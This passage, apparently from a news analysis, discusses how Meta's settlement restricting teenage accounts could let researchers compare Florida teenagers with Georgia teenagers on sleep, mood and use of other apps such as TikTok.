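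Meta's settlement could produce better evidence because Meta knows, or at least estimates, its users' ages. Florida is also outside the agreement, so if Meta doesn't extend the limits there, researchers could compare Florida's teenagers with those in neighbouring Georgia, although Florida has its own restrictions on young people's accounts. The comparison would need to cover sleep, mood and time on other apps, because teenagers who spend less time on Instagram may just have moved to TikTok.
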